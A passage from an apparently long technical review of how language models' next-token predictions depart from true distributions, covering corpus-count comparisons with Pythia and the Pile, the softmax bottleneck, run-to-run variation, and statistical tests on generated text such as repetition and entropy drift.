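| Frequent local phrases | Exaggerates them | Over-rated "one" and other short numbers | Supported, though slight uniform smoothing could contribute |
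| Long-range dependence | Flattens it | Larger errors when the last few symbols were poor predictors | Supported, most clearly by rearranged English |
| Well-formed but rare sentences | Depends on how unusual the word pairs are | Under-rated rare sentences most | Undecided, because the test did not separate the word pairs |
| Sharp, low-entropy contexts | No flattening from sharpness itself | Larger errors in more predictable languages | Possible failure, but temperature and length could explain it |
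| Rare exceptions and repetition | Flattened exceptions; conflicting predictions for repetition | No direct test | Open |

The remainders are evidence against a bias towards short programs, because both waves have equally short formulas but the model learned only one of them. Sensitivity measured in tokens is therefore a better predictor than program length of what small transformers underfit.

The predictions covered neither the overestimation of scrambled strings nor whether output as a whole should be too varied or too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues' results suggest that the latter depends on the amount of data and the variation between training runs as well as on the bias.

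## Tests against the text a model was trained on

The training corpus is the nearest substitute for known probabilities in English. If the corpus is public, researchers can count how often each token follows a given string and compare those frequencies with the model's predictions. Deciding which disagreements are errors is the hard part.

### Why corpus counts minimise the training loss

As mentioned at the start, the empirical next-token distribution has the lowest possible loss on the training corpus. To see why, suppose a context occurs $n$ times and token $i$ follows it in a share $\hat p_i$ of those cases. If the model gives the tokens probabilities $q_i$, its total penalty over the $n$ occurrences is

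$$-n\sum_i \hat p_i \ln q_i = n\left[H(\hat p) + D_{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

where $H(\hat p)$ is the entropy of the counts. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which reaches zero when $q$ equals $\hat p$. A real network can't match the counts for each context separately, because it uses the same weights for all its predictions. The shared weights also let it make sensible predictions in contexts that never occurred in training.

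Counting long strings used to be impractical. A table of every five-token run in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and longer runs need far more space. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) replaced the table with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the sorted list is a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca. Entries that begin with the same string are always next to each other, as the four that begin with "a" are here.

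A program counts a string by using binary search to find the first and last entries of its block. Each count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the string is. The program gets the distribution after "salt and" by counting that phrase and then each of its continuations.

### Pythia models against the Pile

Izzo used this method to compare Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters with their training corpus, the Pile. The test used 83,963 strings of 1 to 64 tokens. Izzo sampled them separately by length and number of occurrences, so that the sample included strings that occur once and others that occur more than a million times.

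For 20% of the sample, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the counts was at most 0.0056, a nearly perfect match. Agreement generally improved with model size and further training. But the results also had a long tail of mismatches, with a cluster near the maximum distance of 1 at every model size. The 20% figure applies only to this sample, because a random sample would consist almost entirely of strings that occur once.

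After a single token, most distances were moderate, but after 64 tokens, most were close to either 0 or 1. The best matches were usually templates and code boilerplate with only one continuation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the best-matched tenth of the sample had a median of about 22,000 occurrences, compared with two for the worst-matched tenth. When the model's predictions didn't match the counts, it usually spread its probability over many tokens instead of confidently predicting a wrong one.

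### When a model should disagree with the counts

The main objection to treating Izzo's distances as errors is that departing from the counts is often correct generalisation. For example, the words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the Pile, so the counts give a probability of 1 to whatever token came next, although hundreds of others would have made sense. The largest model spread its probability widely and had a distance of 1.00 from the counts, but its prediction was surely closer to the truth than the counts were.

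The interpolation formula from earlier shows how far an ideal learner's prediction should be from the counts. If its prior expectation is worth 100 observations, then after two real observations it gives the simpler distribution a weight of 100/102, and its prediction can be as far as 0.98 from the counts. After 14,000 observations, the weight and the maximum distance are both about 0.007.

Sampling error in the counts also shrinks as a context occurs more often. If 300 tokens are equally likely to follow a context, the frequencies from 14,000 independent occurrences will typically be about 0.06 from the true distribution in total variation. Sampling error can't explain a distance of 0.8 after that many occurrences, unless most of them are copies of a few documents.

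Izzo found another departure that looks like good generalisation. Pythia's developers cut the corpus into windows of 2,049 tokens, and during training the models predicted each token from the earlier tokens in its window. Strictly, the loss for a short context therefore depends only on the places where that context starts a window. But the models matched counts from the whole corpus better than counts from the starts of windows. They also matched counts from the starts of windows shifted by 1 or 1,024 tokens just as closely as those from the real windows.

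Not every model was this indifferent to window boundaries. A model that Izzo trained for 1,000 steps on just two batches of text matched the real windows much better than the shifted ones. The models trained on varied text had apparently learned what usually follows a string, wherever the string occurs.

### Frequent contexts with many continuations

Some mismatches involved contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, where sampling error should be small. Among contexts this frequent, the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions tended to be further from the counts when the counts had higher entropy (rank correlation 0.81). Izzo calls this surprising because it suggests that the model represents real uncertainty poorly even with many examples.

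The table gives some of Izzo's examples. The last column is a rough estimate of how often each context would fall at the start of a window in one pass through the corpus, calculated by dividing its number of occurrences by 2,049.

| Context | Occurrences | Distance | Entropy of counts (nats) | Entropy of model (nats) | Expected window openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup ending in "supplementary-" | 6,402,143 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3,100 |
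| Markup ending in "table-fn" | 5,380,615 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 2,600 |
| "ISI" and a blank line | 33,697 | 0.76 | 5.70 | 6.53 | 16 |
| The tag "type" in angle brackets | 18,562 | 0.77 | 3.86 | 6.88 | 9 |
| Code declaring a private text field | 14,151 | 0.79 | 5.74 | 6.91 | 7 |

In the three poorly matched cases, the model's predictions were more uncertain than the corpus warranted. After the "type" tag, the next token in the corpus is about as uncertain as an even choice among 47 tokens, but the model's prediction was as uncertain as an even choice among 970. These are some of the worst cases, so they show the direction of the error only for extreme mismatches.

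The last column suggests that these results, which seemed to conflict with a bias towards low-order statistics, may come from an unfair test. In the middle of a file, the model can use all the earlier code to predict the name of the next private field. It has to predict from the declaration alone only when a window happens to open there, which would happen about seven times. The other 14,000 occurrences train it to make a different prediction, one that also uses the earlier code.

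Nguyen (2024) measured this effect on TinyStories in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* by comparing a normally trained transformer with one that could see only the latest token. Given a single token, the restricted model's predictions were much closer to the bigram counts than the normal model's, though it too did badly after rare tokens. The architecture can therefore learn these distributions much better when training requires nothing else.

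This could also explain why Izzo's model did better on longer contexts. Among frequent contexts with high entropy, the rank correlation between length and distance was −0.70. Izzo suggests that a longer input lets a transformer express more distributions, as step-by-step reasoning does. A simpler possibility is that a longer string already contains most of the useful information, so the model's predictions after it are nearly the same in the middle of a window as at the start. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training a model on windows that often open with the same short contexts.

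Until someone does this, the frequent but uncertain contexts show a real gap between the model and the corpus but remain weak evidence about what the model underfits in ordinary use, where its input is nearly always longer.

### The width of the last layer

The architecture might also make some distributions impossible to represent. A language model's last layer computes a score, or logit, for each token by combining the model's hidden state (a list of numbers) with a fixed vector for that token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

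*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that a narrow last layer limits which distributions a model can produce, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but its hidden state has only 2,560 numbers, so its token scores can vary across contexts in only 2,560 independent ways. If the true log probabilities vary in more ways than that, the model must get some of them wrong.

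*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) illustrates a related problem with the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which form roughly a parallelogram. If the parallelogram were exact, the probabilities in every context would satisfy

$$p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man})$$

Suppose that, of four candidate words, "king" appears next in a text half the time, "woman" the other half, and the other two never. The model minimizes KL divergence, as far as it can, by giving each of the four words a probability of ¼. This flattening would come from the architecture, and it would affect contexts with several unrelated continuations.

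To test whether the width of the last layer explains the mismatches, Izzo gave every context in the sample its own 2,560 adjustable numbers, gave every token its own vector, and fitted them all directly to the counts. The result came far closer to the counts than any of the trained models did, so a layer of that width could have represented much better predictions for these contexts than the models made.

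Izzo cautions that the free fit covers only about 84,000 contexts, whereas training involved about 300 billion predictions. Many of the contexts are also too easy to test the bottleneck, since half have an entropy below 0.24 nats. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a hidden state of just two numbers can give the most likely token in any context its correct probability. A fit restricted to high-entropy contexts would be a harder test.

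Godey and Artzi also suggest why training might miss solutions that the last layer can express. The loss produces a correction for every token's score, but that correction has to pass back through the narrow last layer to reach the rest of the network. In five families of models, including Pythia, the part lost there had 95 to 99% of the length of the whole correction.

The loss is smaller than that figure suggests, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, which leaves the surviving part with about 14 to 31% of the original length. A random projection from 50,000 dimensions to 2,560 would keep about 23%. The layer therefore passes corrections back about as well as a random one of the same width, which supports Godey and Artzi's point that training does not adapt the layer to preserve the most important parts.

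They then trained a transformer with 106 million parameters on a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. It learned to repeat the symbol when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times and there are weights that would solve the task. "Repeat the last symbol" is among the shortest rules to describe, so program length would not have predicted this failure.

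### Differences between training runs

Some of the mismatch is random. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine times each, with different random starting weights and a different grouping of the text each time. On two sets of science questions, answers from the finished runs agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

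Izzo compared these runs with one another and with the counts. Among the 70-million-parameter models, the runs were on average farther from one another than from the counts. We would expect this if random error dominated, because two runs that scattered independently around the counts would differ from each other by roughly 1.4 times as much as either differed from the counts. At the two larger sizes Izzo compared, the runs were closer to one another than to the counts, so random differences between runs explain less of the mismatch.

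The gap that the runs share includes sampling error in the counts, so it isn't necessarily a learning bias. A string that occurs once has only one continuation in the counts. If every run correctly predicts many continuations for it, every run will differ from the counts in the same way. The comparison between runs stops at 410 million parameters, and for larger models Izzo could only follow single runs over time. Most of the contexts that matched worst at the end of those runs had also been among the worst at earlier checkpoints, so the mismatches were not momentary fluctuations.

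Pythia's developers set the initial weights of the two largest models incorrectly, which may have harmed training. On single-token contexts, the 12-billion-parameter model broke the general trend of improvement with size. Izzo is therefore cautious about trends that depend on the largest models. The same caution applies to the two correlations for frequent contexts, which come from the 12-billion-parameter model. Even that model is far smaller than today's leading systems.

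### How far n-gram rules predict a transformer

Izzo's method works only for contexts that occur in the training text. To study new text, Nguyen built predictions from parts of each context. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule either keeps the token, ignores it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. For "the tired dog", one rule replaces "tired" with a wildcard and counts which tokens followed "the", any single token and then "dog" in the training text. There are 378 such rules, and for each prediction Nguyen chose the one whose result was closest to the transformer's output.

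On unseen children's stories, the chosen rule and a 160-million-parameter transformer gave the same most likely token 79% of the time. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. A fixed rule that always uses the longest matching string of up to seven tokens gave the same token as these models only 57% and 44% of the time, respectively.

Nguyen says these rules describe the model's output but don't explain it. Choosing the best of 378 rules after seeing the model's prediction makes the rules look more accurate than they would if chosen beforehand. Even so, the average total variation distance between the best rule's prediction and the model's was 0.27 for the stories and 0.39 for Wikipedia, so short patterns leave out much of what these models predict.

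Nguyen also trained five copies of the story model on the same text in different orders. Where the copies made nearly the same prediction, some n-gram rule usually matched it well, even in rare contexts. In many of these cases, the matching rule used only the end of the context. The mixture model assumes this fallback to shorter contexts, but an ideal learner would also do it in rare contexts.

Larger models matched the simplest rules less closely. Across story models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the average distance to the best rule using at most one token rose from 0.69 to 0.72, while the distance to the best rule using up to seven tokens stayed at about 0.27. Michaelov and colleagues found the same shift towards longer patterns during training.

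Too much training can reverse part of this learning. A 1.4-billion-parameter model that Nguyen trained for ten passes through the stories began to memorise them. Its predictions from only the last few tokens then got worse, even on the training stories. Nguyen attributes this to memorisation using up capacity that the model had used for shorter patterns.

### The shape of predictions and the imprint of vocabulary

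A model might impose the same general shape on all its predictions, whatever the text requires. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted each prediction's scores from highest to lowest. In every model they tried, the $r$-th highest score was close to

$$z_{(r)} = \mu - \alpha \ln r$$

which makes the corresponding probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. If this held exactly for the whole vocabulary, an $\alpha$ of 1.4 would give the top token a probability of about a third, and an $\alpha$ of 1.7 would give it nearly a half. Trained models had average slopes in about this range.

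Sorted random numbers from a bell curve fit the formula almost as well, so the nearly straight line alone is not evidence of a bias. The slope does depend on training, since it was only about 0.2 in untrained Pythia models. But natural text could have slopes similar to those of the trained models. To detect underfitting, researchers would have to measure the slope of the corpus counts after the same frequent contexts, which Narashiman and colleagues did not do.

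The overall vocabulary of a corpus also affects what a model does well. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four corpora. On all ten benchmarks, models did better when the word frequencies in the training corpus were closer to those in the benchmark. When they selected documents from one corpus to match the vocabulary of seven tasks, accuracy on those tasks rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of improvement in the match. Four other tasks showed no such trend.

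These results don't show that models rely too much on single-word frequencies, the simplest statistics of text. Choosing documents by vocabulary also affects which topics and styles are included, and even a perfect model of each corpus would do better on familiar material.

### Which way the errors lean

A model's departure from the counts is an error if moving its predictions towards the counts reduces its loss on new text. Liu and colleagues tested this with the ∞-gram, which finds the longest ending of the current context that occurs in the corpus and uses the frequencies of the tokens that followed it there. They mixed these frequencies with the models' predictions, choosing the mixing weights on separate text.

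This helped even models whose training corpus was the Pile, the same text that supplied the counts:

| Model | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with counts | Reduction in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 14.08 | 10.79 | 0.27 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 8.61 | 7.36 | 0.16 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 7.77 | 6.76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | 0.11 |

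These models had therefore not learned some of the useful information in their own training text, and smaller models had missed more of it. The objection about correct generalisation does not apply, because the improvement appears on new text.

The information came from specific strings, often long ones. The longest match was typically six tokens. When it was at least 15 tokens, the counts gave the correct next token a probability above one half in more than 75% of cases. The models gave too little weight to these matches, which fits the prediction that they flatten long and specific patterns.

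The result doesn't show that simplicity is the cause, because any learner with limited memory would fail to retain some of the strings in hundreds of billions of tokens. Some of the gain may also come from passages that occur in both the training and test text, although Liu and colleagues removed training documents with heavy overlap.

Other evidence that models fall back on simpler statistics is less clear. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the probabilities from Pythia models with those from five-token statistics of Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. We would expect this if smaller models fall back on short-range counts more often.

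*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that a model's output is closer to the overall token frequencies when the model is less certain. It also identifies neurons that move the output towards or away from those frequencies. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) likewise argues that language models encode overall token frequencies and moderate their influence. Moving towards the overall frequencies is reasonable when the context contains little information. It would be underfitting only if the models moved closer to them than the text justifies.

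Izzo's frequent, high-entropy contexts would be a good place to check for a bias towards simpler statistics, because the counts there are reliable. In the worst cases, the models spread too much probability over other tokens, but Izzo does not report which ones. If the excess went mostly to tokens that are common overall or common after the last word or two, the error leans towards simpler statistics. If it was spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, the error is closer to the uniform smoothing that Hewitt and colleagues proposed.

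## Tests on the text a model generates

Researchers can use corpus counts to test a model only on strings that recur, and few long strings do. To test longer passages, they have the model generate text and compare it with human text. They can check how quickly new words appear, whether a name returns hundreds of words later, or how often whole phrases recur. They don't need to know the true probabilities for this comparison, but the results depend heavily on how they draw the samples.

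### From probabilities to text

Pure sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. Other methods favour likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and beam search keeps the most probable of several candidate continuations. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

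These methods can hide an error or create one. The table applies three of them to the bread example from the start, with probabilities for "hot", "warm" and "cold":

| Method | Perfect model | Flattening model |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.81, 0.14, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Greedy decoding | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

At a temperature of 0.7, the flattening model produces almost exactly the right text, and the perfect model appears to exaggerate. Greedy decoding removes the difference between them. Tests of what a model learned therefore need pure sampling.

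Even in pure samples, a large fault in long text can come from a tiny error in next-token prediction. The model predicts from human text during training but from its own output during generation, so each slip becomes part of the context for later predictions. If a model gives implausible tokens a total probability of 0.1% at each step, about 64% of its 1,024-token samples will contain at least one such token, and the model must then continue from text unlike anything in its corpus.

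### Word frequencies and vocabulary growth

Zipf's law relates a word's frequency in a text to its rank, and Heaps' law describes how the number of distinct words grows as a power of the text's length. In Shakespeare's complete works, the Heaps exponent is about 0.77, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the number of distinct words by about 1.7.

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, trained an LSTM to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, then generated 2 million characters from it by pure sampling. The frequencies of single words and word pairs in the generated text were almost identical to Shakespeare's. Its vocabulary grew slightly faster than his, perhaps because a character-level model can invent words, such as "inherites".

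But matching Zipf's law is easy. Even random typing on 26 letter keys and a space bar comes very close. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each word about 27 times less likely, so frequency falls roughly as rank to the power −1.01. *Evaluating Computational Language Models with Scaling Properties of Natural Language* (Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) found that shuffled Wikipedia text and simple n-gram models also passed both tests.

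Comparing generated text with real text is a stricter test than comparing it with an idealised law. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) applied this test to a million samples from each of several models trained on English Wikipedia. It measured the distance between two distributions as the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which can range from 0 to 1. For the ranked word frequencies of a transformer with 205 million parameters, the distance was 0.004 under pure sampling and 0.029 under nucleus sampling. The sampling method mattered far more for text length, where the distance rose from 0.031 under pure sampling to 0.481 under beam sampling.

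For individual words, the frequency error was 0.0069 for the transformer and 0.0029 for a plain trigram model. The paper defines this error as the largest for any one word, so it is a poor measure of how well a model matches the frequencies of rare words. The trigram model wrote much worse text despite its lower error, so a good match on word frequencies is weak evidence about what else a model has learned.

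The short-context mixture described earlier would pass a test of word frequencies however badly it handled distant cues. Averaged over all the contexts in a corpus, the true probability of "water" and the best prediction from the last few words both equal the word's overall frequency. Mixing the two in fixed proportions leaves that average unchanged, so the model can ignore the chemistry cue without using "water" too rarely overall. Accurate word frequencies are expected, because models learn low-order statistics first, but they do not help to decide between the explanations.

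Vocabulary growth within a document is more informative, but it does not settle whether the models' errors resemble Hewitt and colleagues' nearly uniform smoothing or a preference for common words. Nucleus samples from the transformers matched human text best, though the match worsened as documents grew longer. Since nucleus sampling removes unlikely words, pure samples probably contained too many distinct words. That would fit nearly uniform smoothing better, and it would also fit Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that the tail of a model's distribution is unreliable. However, truncation also removes rare words that belong in the text, which may be why it worsened the match in overall word frequencies.

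### Words that come in clusters

In human text, words cluster by topic. An article about a glacier may use "moraine" ten times, and the next hundred articles not at all. Taylor's law measures this clustering. The experimenter cuts a text into equal segments, counts each word in every segment, and finds each word's mean count $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Across words,

$$\sigma \propto \mu^{\zeta}$$

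When words occur at random, $\zeta$ is 0.5, so the count of a word that is 100 times as common varies 10 times as much. In WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, $\zeta$ is 0.62, so the count varies about 17 times as much.

In their 2019 work, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii trained models on this collection and measured one sampled text from each:

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Taylor exponent |
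|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | – | 0.62 |
| WikiText-2, shuffled | – | 0.50 |
| Five-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing | 215.4 | 0.50 |
| Simple recurrent network | 164.5 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | 113.2 | 0.52 |
| LSTM with stronger regularisation | 64.3 | 0.58 |
| The same with a cache of recent words | 50.4 | 0.59 |

Words clustered less in the models' text than in human text, and models that predicted better usually came closer to human text. Both results match the prediction that models weaken long-range dependence, but do so less as they improve. The sampled texts were drawn from the models' unaltered probabilities, so truncation cannot be the cause.

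But a model can get the right exponent for the wrong reason, because a word that repeats within one paragraph raises the count for that segment just as a word that returns throughout an article does. An earlier paper, *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2018), noted that the cache model tended to repeat words locally. Lower perplexity also did not always bring more clustering. A version of the regularised LSTM with a more expressive last layer, designed to relieve the softmax bottleneck, had a slightly lower perplexity (62.4) than the original but an exponent of only 0.54. With one text per model, small differences like this may be due to chance.

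Another test measures the gaps between rare words. If rare words cluster, short gaps tend to occur near other short gaps. In Shakespeare this correlation fades slowly and is still visible a thousand gaps later. In the text from the 2017 character model it was close to zero at every distance. The model failed this test completely, but it read only the latest 128 characters, or roughly 25 words, so it could hardly have kept track of anything further back.

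The LSTM does better on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one character helps predict another a fixed distance later. In Shakespeare and the *Wall Street Journal*, mutual information fell rapidly and levelled off after about ten characters, and the LSTM reproduced this closely. It fell much more slowly in Wikipedia's source code, where markup links distant characters, and the model trained on that text reproduced the slower decline too. In ordinary prose, however, the measure barely detects long-range dependence. Most pairs of symbols are too rare to count reliably, and with whole words the curve levels off after two or three steps. A model can therefore match the mutual information of its training text and still lack the correlations between rare words.

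All of these models are small and old, and most are LSTMs. The results support the prediction for models of that era, but they are weak evidence of how far a large transformer of 2026 falls short.

### Loops and returning phrases

Repetition is the best-known fault of generated text. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 often gets stuck in a loop, repeating the same sentence. A decoder that looks for the most probable text can produce loops even from a perfect model, so loops alone don't show that a model prefers simple strings. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, even though that sequence is extremely unlikely.

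*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that repetition also appears when a model predicts a single word after human text. A transformer's predicted next word had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. This comparison is unfair if it uses only the model's top choice, because even a perfect model's top choices can repeat more often than human text does. For example, if every context had two possible next words, an already used one with 60% probability and a new one with 40%, a perfect model's top choice would always be the used word. A fair test would compare 49% with the total probability the model gives to words from the preceding 128.

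*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the generated text across five datasets. A model trained on repetitive text should repeat itself, whatever its learning bias.

Under pure sampling, the excess of loops disappears. Whitammer and colleagues' plain GPT-2 samples, described earlier, had too few distant returns, as a bias towards short contexts predicts. They had no extra loops, although a bias towards simple strings predicts them.

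More recent models show a similar shortage, but with a large complication. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, compared stories from four GPT models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, with human books of matching length. Each source had 100 texts, and their average length ranged from about 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 600,000 for GPT-5.

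The method starts by counting repeated strings. "Banana" contains five overlapping pairs of letters, of which three are distinct (ba, an, na), so two are repeats. To see how fast repetition dies out as strings get longer, Tanaka-Ishii used measures including

$$H_2(m) = -\log_2 \sum_w p_w^2$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the $m$-character strings in a text that are identical to $w$. The sum is the collision probability from the section on artificial languages, here the chance that two strings drawn at random from the same text match. After a correction for the limited length of the text, Tanaka-Ishii fitted this curve with a power of $m$ and with a power of its logarithm. A larger exponent means that matches become scarce faster as the strings get longer.

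The average exponents for the human books stayed about the same regardless of length. Those for the GPT stories rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and the values for GPT-5 and its smaller version were well above the human ones. Tanaka-Ishii interprets this as weaker reuse of earlier material. Measured by the longest repeated string alone, however, GPT-5 was close to the human average, while the earlier GPT models had many long, uninformative repeats, so a model can stop looping and still reuse its own phrases too rarely.

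All four models had been post-trained, which may have taught them to avoid repetition. The human books came from Project Gutenberg, which is mostly older works, so changes in literary style may explain some of the gap. The result is consistent with the GPT-2 samples, but it can't show that the base models behind these assistants have the same fault.

### Entropy that grows with length

A model's entropy at each step measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A perfect model's average entropy while generating text would equal its average log loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the two differ in LSTMs and transformers. As the generated text gets longer, its entropy rises sharply and it becomes less coherent.

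In their work on entropy calibration, Cao and colleagues tested this at a temperature of 1 in base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, story or program, plus any story prompt or coding problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on, but the entropy on their own text kept rising. This mismatch is the clearest fault that remains in recent base models under pure sampling.

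Excess entropy on articles and stories fell only slowly as models grew. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it fell roughly as model size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times as large had about a quarter less. In Llama 2 and Pythia, size made almost no difference. On code, the exponent in the newer families was about −0.35, so a model ten times as large had less than half the excess entropy.

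The timing of the gap suggests that uniform flattening is not the cause. The flattening model in the bread example has an entropy of 0.94 nats and a log loss of 0.82, so its excess uncertainty would appear at the first generated token. In real models, the entropy starts close to the log loss and rises later. Their average uncertainty is therefore about right after human text, as Nakkiran and colleagues' argument about easy wins implies, and the excess comes from contexts that the models wrote themselves.

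Very small errors are enough to cause it. For a model whose KL divergence from the true distribution is $\varepsilon$ per token, the gap at step $t$ can be as large as

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 nats, which would be a superb score, this worst-case limit still reaches about 1 nat by the thousandth token.

To explain the slow improvement, Cao and colleagues analysed an imaginary model that goes off the rails whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the $i$th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, the chance of producing such a token shrinks with the number of training tokens $m$ as

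$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

The theory predicts that halving the risk takes eight times as much training text for the code dataset, where $\alpha$ is 1.5, and roughly a thousand times as much for the stories, where $\alpha$ is 1.11. The measured exponents were fairly close to the predicted ones, though three datasets is a small sample for testing a theory.

This explanation requires a long tail of rare events, but not a preference for simple functions. It also fits better with nearly uniform smoothing, which gives every implausible token a little probability, than with prediction from the last few words, which gives most of them almost none. The earlier predictions did not cover drift, so drift is not evidence for or against them.

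Lowering the temperature, like the instruction tuning mentioned at the start, reduces entropy but raises log loss. The temperature that removes the excess entropy is similar for models of different sizes. In the largest models, instruction tuning pushed the entropy below the log loss. Base models write with too much variety, but someone who studied only those tuned models could easily conclude that language models write with too little.

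### Random digits and coin flips

Assistants asked for a random number between 1 and 10 give a few numbers far too often. These uneven answers may be accurate predictions, because a base model predicts what follows a request in text, and people also favour certain numbers when they try to pick one at random. Post-training may also have narrowed an assistant's choices. The uneven answers therefore don't necessarily contradict the argument that an even distribution is about the simplest thing a model can learn.

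A fairer test gives a base model a context that random data would naturally continue, such as a page from a table of random digits. Such tables are common online, and uneven predictions for them would raise the model's loss. Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 0.28 and each of the other nine digits 0.08. The excess loss is about 0.098 nats per digit, or 98 nats per thousand digits, and the model could remove it by shifting the same few probabilities in all such tables. By this argument, a base model should generate random digits much better when continuing a table than when simply asked for them.

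The prompt should also include several dozen digits from a true random source. Suppose a model predicts both kinds of text perfectly and initially assigns odds of 100 to 1 that a person made up the digits with the uneven probabilities above. Each digit from a real random-digit table shifts the log odds by 0.098 on average, so the model needs about 47 digits to reach even odds. If it has to generate those digits itself, it will probably start with too many 7s, which raise the odds it assigns to a human author and make it continue in the same way.

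Coin flips can separate explanations that digits can't separate. Of the two biases distinguished earlier, the one towards simple distributions would make heads and tails equally likely, and the one towards simple strings would make the model repeat the same side too often. Imitating people would make it switch sides too often, as people tend to do when they make up coin flips.

As predicted, Ranga and colleagues' small transformer learned evenly distributed numbers almost perfectly, so training on random data is evidently enough to produce nearly even predictions. The trained GPT-2 models that Goldblum and colleagues tested wrote bits far too regular for coin flips, but they may have copied that regularity from their training text. Settling the question for base models trained on ordinary text requires a prompt that makes clear that random data should follow.

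### What people expect next

Researchers can also ask people to guess the next word and compare the spread of their guesses with a model's probabilities. If nearly everyone says "hot" after the sentence about bread, a model that gives "hot" a probability of only 0.6 seems to underweight the cue.

However, guessing a word is a different task from writing one. People who guess offer the obvious word, but a writer may have mentioned the oven in order to say that the bread was "burnt" or "gone". The base model learned from writing, so if guesses are more concentrated than writing, even a perfect model of text will look too uncertain compared with the guesses.

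Small panels add noise. If 40 people guess the word, and each has a 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 chance of saying "hot", "warm" and "cold", two such panels will differ by about 0.10 in total variation distance on average. That is as large as the flattening model's error, so the distance between a model and one panel is hard to interpret without a second panel. Even if a model differs from people more than they differ from one another, it may have learned correctly how writers continue a sentence, so we can't settle the question of flattening with human guesses.

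## Telling learning bias from noise, architecture, data and character

The flattening model in the bread example gives "hot" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7. The cause could be a bias towards simple functions, but it could also be chance, a limit of the architecture, skewed data or the model's character. To tell these apart, we need to know how the error changes with another training run, more text, a different architecture or a different subject.

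### What the rival explanations predict

Random error should change direction from run to run. If separate runs typically miss by 0.1 in either direction, the average of 25 runs should miss by only about 0.02. A simplicity bias would leave the average near 0.6 however many runs we added. But changing the random seed doesn't remove chance effects in the corpus. If the corpus happens to contain too few sentences about hot bread, that shortage affects every run.

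The amount of disagreement between training runs is a poor guide to what causes their errors. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that separately trained Pythia models disagreed most about rare tokens and content words, where a simplicity bias would often produce large errors too. We therefore have to compare the direction of the errors across runs. A few bad runs can also distort an average. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), two of the nine retrained 410-million-parameter Pythia models were far from the rest after their loss jumped suddenly during training.

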